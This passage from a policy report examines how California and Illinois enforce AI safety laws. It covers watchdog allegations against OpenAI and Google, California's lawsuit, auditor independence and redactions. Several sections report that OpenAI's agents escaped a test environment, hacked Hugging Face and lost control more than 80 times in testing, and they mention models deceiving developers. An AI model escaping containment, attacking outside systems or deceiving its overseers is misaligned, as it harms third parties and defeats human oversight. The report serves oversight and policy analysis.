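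SB 813 could still influence conduct through the courts. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the new rules counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. The agency must also try to avoid duplicate audits by accepting those that companies have done for substantially similar purposes. An Illinois audit might eventually count in California too, if the agency finds that it meets California's requirements.

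### The first alleged breaches

Outsiders began accusing developers of breaking their own frameworks before either state had an audit system. The February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex's missing safeguards arose less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. The company said its tests and internal experts had found that the model couldn't work independently for long periods. It also said it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute measures.

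The Midas Project, which made the allegation, replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked the ability. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 sets such a low floor. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

Google's dispute that month was about what counts as a new model. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher recounts that Google first said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and was covered by the existing evaluations. Google later added that it had done further safety tests and that the model was safe to launch. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.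 Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on that newer model, but outsiders can't confirm this.

The September allegation against OpenAI is easier to check. In the framework it published in May for California, OpenAI says it will place each new model in one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The published reports for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't mention these tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project counted at least three violations during the year.

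OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied, and pointed to its Preparedness Framework. It did assess the models under that older document in its reports, and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, so it couldn't fill that gap.

OpenAI may have assigned the missing tiers internally without publishing them, or it may never have assigned them. Its public reports don't show which, but an auditor with access to the company's records could find out quickly.

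### California's lawsuit

The largest enforcement action so far followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. A coalition of 15 states asked OpenAI for answers, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office).

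California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The two statutes on its first page are the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

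General laws can threaten developers more than the penalty for a single violation suggests. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct and an order to change their practices. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the defendants would together owe $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation per person misled, and on that basis the total for a million misled users could be $5 billion.

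The case also shows how little a regulator may know. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

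The difference between 80 and 27 wouldn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke a reporting duty. Illinois's definition of a critical safety incident, which closely follows California's, includes a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A case without injuries can still qualify if the model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if this happens during a test designed to provoke deception. Many of the 80 cases might therefore fall outside the definition, which is a reason for the broader reporting Governor Newsom asked officials to consider.

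### Who pays the auditor

An auditor has a reason to be lenient when the company it audits can replace it next year, even if the audit fee doesn't depend on the result. Illinois and California both let developers choose and pay their auditors.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different way of choosing, paying and checking auditors at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), they report that auditors chosen by the plants often recorded pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

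The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from the source of the auditors' pay. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging an AI safeguard. Still, this is strong evidence that the terms of an audit can affect both the report and the company's conduct. Illinois could adapt the idea fairly easily, since it already charges large developers a share of its administrative costs. It could add auditors' fees to that charge and assign the auditors itself.

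AI investigations can also be expensive because testing or analysing a large model's behaviour can require a lot of computing. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a contractor who worked for Redwood Research, another research organisation, to investigate. They accepted no fee, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's systems. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse and had to leave much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable. According to an article reproduced in *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney), the model they used belonged to the same family as one that took part in the attack.

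OpenAI also chose the dates the investigators could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. But it extended their access from two days to six when they pointed out gaps, and it shared unredacted transcripts. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, though they acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

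METR also acknowledged that, in its report on four developers, it contested relatively few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It receives access and computing credits from AI companies for its wider research, and it gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. An investigator that needs a company's permission has less freedom than one with a legal right of access, though none of this proves that METR's conclusions are wrong.

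The supply of independent experts is small too. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others, recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has moved to the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Strict rules on conflicts of interest could exclude many of the people who know enough to do an audit.

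### What redactions can hide

A developer has good reason to keep some details out of an audit report, because a description of a weak filter could help an attacker. The Illinois General Assembly's text, though, allows the developer to give the same redacted version to the state emergency agency and the attorney general, even when they ask to see the report. The developer must keep the unredacted copy for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, and must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

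An official may therefore have to decide whether to investigate without seeing the paragraph that would justify it. One remedy is to have the auditor report on the redactions. Wijk and colleagues did so at the top of their report, writing that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI let them publish only thirty verbatim, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.

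Anthropic proposed a similar safeguard in June 2026. Its plan, quoted in the California committee's analysis, would give an outside evaluator the unredacted risk report and access to the company's most capable models. The evaluator would then publish a review covering whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they hid anything material. It could also publicly disagree with the company's risk estimate, which an Illinois auditor has no duty to do.

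### Promises that nobody can break

Even an independent auditor with full access can only compare a company's conduct with what the company promised. If a framework promises "appropriate" testing, almost any amount of testing will pass. Gallagher expects an audit of Anthropic's compliance framework would probably find that the company had followed it, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. Anthropic would dispute that description, but the same problem applies to any developer that writes its own standard.

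A company can also rewrite its promise. SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but nobody has to approve the justification.

Despite the lack of systematic checks that ARI criticised, the Carnegie report presents SB 53 as a promising way to collect evidence for later policy. But it lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early decisions that could shape California's approach for years. Officials could let companies choose their tests but still require details that an auditor can check. For each danger, they could require a framework to name the test, the result that triggers a safeguard, the person who decides and the record that proves the decision was made.

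Such details would make conduct easier to verify, but a company could still choose a weak test. Gallagher therefore wants someone other than the developers to write the standards, as in American accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal agency oversees the board. The usual objection is that AI changes too quickly for fixed technical rules, and a poor standard could make every company run the same outdated test. A regulator could reduce that risk by specifying the result and letting companies choose how to achieve it, as in the example of a 10% limit on successful attacks. It would then need a common test good enough for the limit to mean the same thing at every company.
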